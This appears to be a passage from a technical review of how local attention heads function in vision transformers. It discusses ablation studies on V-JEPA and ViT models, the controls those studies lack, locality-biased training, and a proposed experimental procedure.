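A fixed kernel doesn't have to be local. It could exactly reproduce a head that attends evenly to every token, because that pattern is also stable. Recovering accuracy with fixed kernels therefore shows that the routing is stable, but showing that it must be short-range requires a comparison. One comparison would put kernels into the most global quarter of heads. Another would move each local kernel several patches to the side, keeping its weights but lengthening its distance. If the displaced kernels recovered as much accuracy as the local ones, the model would need a stable pattern but not a local one.

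### How local heads reach distant tokens

Mean attention distance describes one step in one layer. In a stack of layers that each average over a 3 by 3 block, the distance an effect spreads grows with the square root of depth. After 24 such layers, the spread has a standard deviation of 4 patches along each axis, enough for some of the effect to get from the centre of a 14 by 14 grid to its edge.

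Yang and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA's local heads combine in this way. They kept either the half of the heads with the shortest spatial distances or the half with the longest, and ablated the others. They then changed the central token slightly, by 2% of its vector's length, and measured the response of every other token at each depth:

$$g(i) = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert F^{+}(i) - F^{-}(i)\rVert}{2\varepsilon} .$$

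$F^{+}(i)$ and $F^{-}(i)$ are the vectors of token $i$ after changes of size $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions. The average covers four directions and 174 videos. For the 52 tokens on the border of the grid, the ratio is the response with the local half divided by the response with the global half.

In the early layers, the global half produced a stronger response at the border than the local half, as its longer distances would suggest. The local half gradually overtook it in deeper layers. By the last layer, the local half's effects had also spread to other moments in the video, although most of its heads have short temporal distances too.

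So a network without its most global heads can still carry effects across the image. The comparison shows less clearly how far the effects reach, because the global half gave weaker responses overall. A model that amplifies every change will have a larger response at the border even if its effects fade just as quickly with distance. Dividing each border response by the response near the centre would separate reach from strength.

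"Local" is also a loose term here, because the two groups of 192 heads are split at this model's median distance, and some heads in the local group may be only slightly below it. The test also does not show that the deep responses help with any task, since a strong response to a small disturbance can be useless or even harmful.

### Controls that the video experiment lacks

The most serious gap in the ablation result is that Yang and colleagues did not compare the local heads with random sets drawn from the same layers. Short distances were most common in the middle layers, where important heads were also common. Ablating the 96 most local heads may therefore have removed most of the attention in a few layers, which could do more damage than removing a little from each. The 3,000 random trials can't rule this out, because they removed an average of four heads per layer.

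The choice of ablation method could also matter. Mean replacement gives every token the same head output, a pattern later layers may never have received. Replacing the head's output with its output on another video would keep the normal variation between tokens while breaking the connection to the current input. A conclusion that held under both methods would be much safer.

The tasks were small. The action task used 720 videos to train the classifier and 280 to test it, so the 9.3-point gap between the local and the important set amounts to 26 test videos. Each accuracy has a sampling error of up to about 3 points, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

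The classifier was refitted after each ablation, so the results measure how easily a linear classifier can find the answer, not how the intact model would use the information. Ablating the least important quarter of heads raised accuracy on actions in all four models, by 3.9 to 12.9 points. Those heads are very unlikely to be that harmful to the model itself. More likely, a classifier trained on 720 examples does better when the vectors contain less irrelevant variation, or the ranking of heads is partly fitted to the test videos.

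The experiment therefore supports the claim that V-JEPA's local heads together supply much of the information that makes actions easy to classify. It doesn't show what any individual head does. It also doesn't show whether the same is true of image models, whose heads have no motion to track and which often learn from class labels.

### Single heads in an image model

In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues compared the importance of individual heads with their spatial patterns in a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. They set one head's attention matrix to zero at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities and the output of that head's layer changed. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, half from the classes the model recognised best and half from those it recognised worst.

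One of the two most important heads was in the first layer, and its patches each attended almost entirely to themselves. By mean attention distance, it is about as local as a head can be, but its importance can't come from gathering detail from neighbouring patches. Li, Wang and colleagues found other heads with a similar pattern that mattered much less. In those heads, patches attended to themselves less strongly, and the strength varied more between images. This may be why those heads mattered less, although differences in the value vectors could also explain it.

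A head in the second layer, in which every patch attended to the patch directly above, showed the opposite combination. Removing it changed the layer's output considerably but left the predictions almost the same. A head in the third layer has the same pattern and may make up for the loss. This is a plausible case of the redundancy that would hide local heads from a ranking. Removing both heads would test this, but Li, Wang and colleagues removed only one at a time, which they name as a limitation. The second and third layers each had a head for each of the four directions (left, right, above and below), so there are several pairs to test.

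The other most important head shows how much the result can depend on the ablation method. It was also in the first layer, and its importance came from the CLS token's attention to itself. The CLS token enters that layer as the same vector for every image. If it attends almost only to itself, the head adds nearly the same vector to it each time, which carries almost no information about the image. Setting the head's output to zero hurts predictions because later layers have always received that vector. Replacing the output with its mean would keep the vector, so the head would probably look unimportant.

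Li, Wang and colleagues also zeroed parts of a head's attention matrix separately. For one photograph of a macaw, a head in the last layer mattered because of attention between the CLS token and the patches, and the CLS token attended to the blue of the bird's wings. Mean attention distance leaves out this part of the matrix. Anyone who ablates a head because of its distance should therefore disable only its attention between patches, since the result may otherwise reflect the CLS attention, which the distance does not measure.

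### Training a model to attend differently

Ablation shows what a finished model relies on. Changing attention during training addresses a different question, whether a certain pattern helps a model learn.

Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, added a preference for nearby patches to the attention scores before the softmax:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} + \alpha_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta_y^2}{\sigma_{i,y}^2} + \frac{\Delta_x^2}{\sigma_{i,x}^2}\right)\right) .$$

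$\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_x$ are the distances between patches $i$ and $j$ in rows and columns. The added term equals $\alpha_i$ for the query's own patch and approaches zero for distant patches. The model computes the strength $\alpha_i$ and the widths $\sigma_{i,y}$ and $\sigma_{i,x}$ from each query, so training can make the preference weak or strong.

As a second change, Hajimiri and colleagues added an attention step without parameters just before the classifier. This step mixes the patch tokens into the CLS token, so the labels influence the patch tokens too. They trained models on ImageNet-1k with each change separately and with both. They then froze the models and trained a small network on the patch tokens to label image regions in the ADE20K dataset. The segmentation scores give the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions.

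| Model | Tiny: segmentation | Tiny: ImageNet accuracy | Base: segmentation | Base: ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 17.3 | 72.4 | 28.4 | 81.0 |
| With local preference | 19.0 | 73.2 | 30.3 | 82.0 |
| With output step | 21.6 | 73.7 | 29.9 | 82.2 |
| With both | 23.5 | 73.9 | 32.6 | 82.3 |

The local preference improved segmentation by nearly two points on its own, and by about two to three when added to a model that already had the output step. Most of the tiny model's 6.2-point headline gain comes from the output step, which is unrelated to locality.

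Even the smaller gain may not come from local attention itself. The added term also gives the model information about which patches are close together, which it otherwise has to learn from its position embeddings. Removing those embeddings lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.0 points in the ordinary tiny model, but by only 0.8 points in the version with both changes. A good control would be a term that favoured a ring of more distant patches, because it would supply position information without favouring neighbours.

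A stricter form of the idea limits each head to a fixed field of view. *LookHere* (2024) does this through the position encoding and leaves the rest of the architecture unchanged. The restricted models performed better on images larger than those in training, especially when the objects were small. The study's best explanation for one benefit is that the limits stop patch tokens in the deeper layers from losing their connection to their own place in the image. If so, restricted attention is useful in late layers, where ordinary classifiers have hardly any local heads. But the explanation came after the results, and the restriction changes every head at once.

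Changing where heads attend doesn't guarantee any benefit. Nozawa and colleagues trained heads to specialise in different image regions and tested their two objectives separately. The first objective alone spread the heads over different parts of the image, but the overlap between the attention maps and the true objects rose only from 63.7% to 63.9%, and a method that locates objects from the patch features became less accurate on two of three datasets. Only the two objectives together improved both results.

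The overlap score is also limited as evidence of function, because it is computed directly from the attention maps. If training makes the maps follow objects more closely, the score rises whether or not later computation uses the difference.

Their image-retrieval test, which searches for pictures containing a given object, is more informative because it depends on the model's output. For each object in a query image, Nozawa and colleagues kept the two last-layer heads that attended most to the object's region and switched off the other 14. On the COCO collection, this raised the share of relevant pictures among the top 100 from 52.7% to 55.9% in the model with specialised heads, and from 54.2% to 55.2% in ordinary DINOv2. Selecting heads by where they attend therefore changed what the output represented. A comparison with two randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain depends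 on the selection. The test also selected heads by the image region they attended to, not by how far they attended from the query token.

Attention transfer gives a new model only the attention patterns of a pre-trained one. It doesn't isolate distance either, because those patterns also vary with the content of each image. Transferring one fixed kernel per head would preserve the typical distances and directions but remove the dependence on content. Comparing the two results would show how much of the transfer's benefit is spatial.

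### A test for the role of local heads

The following procedure combines the strongest parts of these experiments with the missing controls. It is designed for a ViT-B/16 with 144 heads.

1. **State the hypothesis before measuring.** An example is that local heads in the first six layers supply detail from neighbouring patches, which the model needs to recognise shapes that cross patch borders. This names the heads, the content and the use.

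2. **Select the heads on separate images.** Measure distances with rescaled rows, divide them by the uniform baseline and fix a threshold, such as half the baseline. Set aside heads whose patches attend almost only to themselves, since they can't supply anything from the neighbours.

3. **Draw matched control sets.** Each should contain the same number of non-local heads from every layer, with outputs of similar size. A hundred random sets would show how much the damage varies by chance. In a layer where most heads are local, test only some of them so that enough others remain for the match.

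4. **Ablate the whole set in more than one way.** Replace the outputs with their averages, and in a second run with outputs from other images. Leave attention to and from the CLS token unchanged. Testing heads singly and in pairs afterwards would reveal whether some of them duplicate each other.

5. **Disturb only the spatial pattern.** Put a fixed kernel in place of each head's attention, then move the kernel several patches to the side. The displaced kernel has the same weights, applied to the wrong neighbours. Do the same to the control heads, in case any displacement is harmful.

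6. **Measure one task that should suffer and one that should not.** Deciding whether a line continues across a patch border should require the neighbours, whereas naming the colour of a single patch should not. The tasks should be about equally difficult for the intact model. Test first with the original classifiers, which shows what the model was using, and then with refitted ones, which shows what information remains.

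7. **Compare the losses.** With $L$ for the loss of accuracy, A for the task that should suffer and B for the other,

$$E = \left(L_A^{\text{local}} - L_A^{\text{control}}\right) - \left(L_B^{\text{local}} - L_B^{\text{control}}\right) .$$

If $E$ is close to zero, the local heads have no special role in task A, however much accuracy falls overall. If $E$ is clearly positive, the model needs these heads for task A. The kernels can then be used to test whether the heads need to be local. If they do, accuracy on task A should largely recover with the kernels in their original place and fall again when the kernels are moved.
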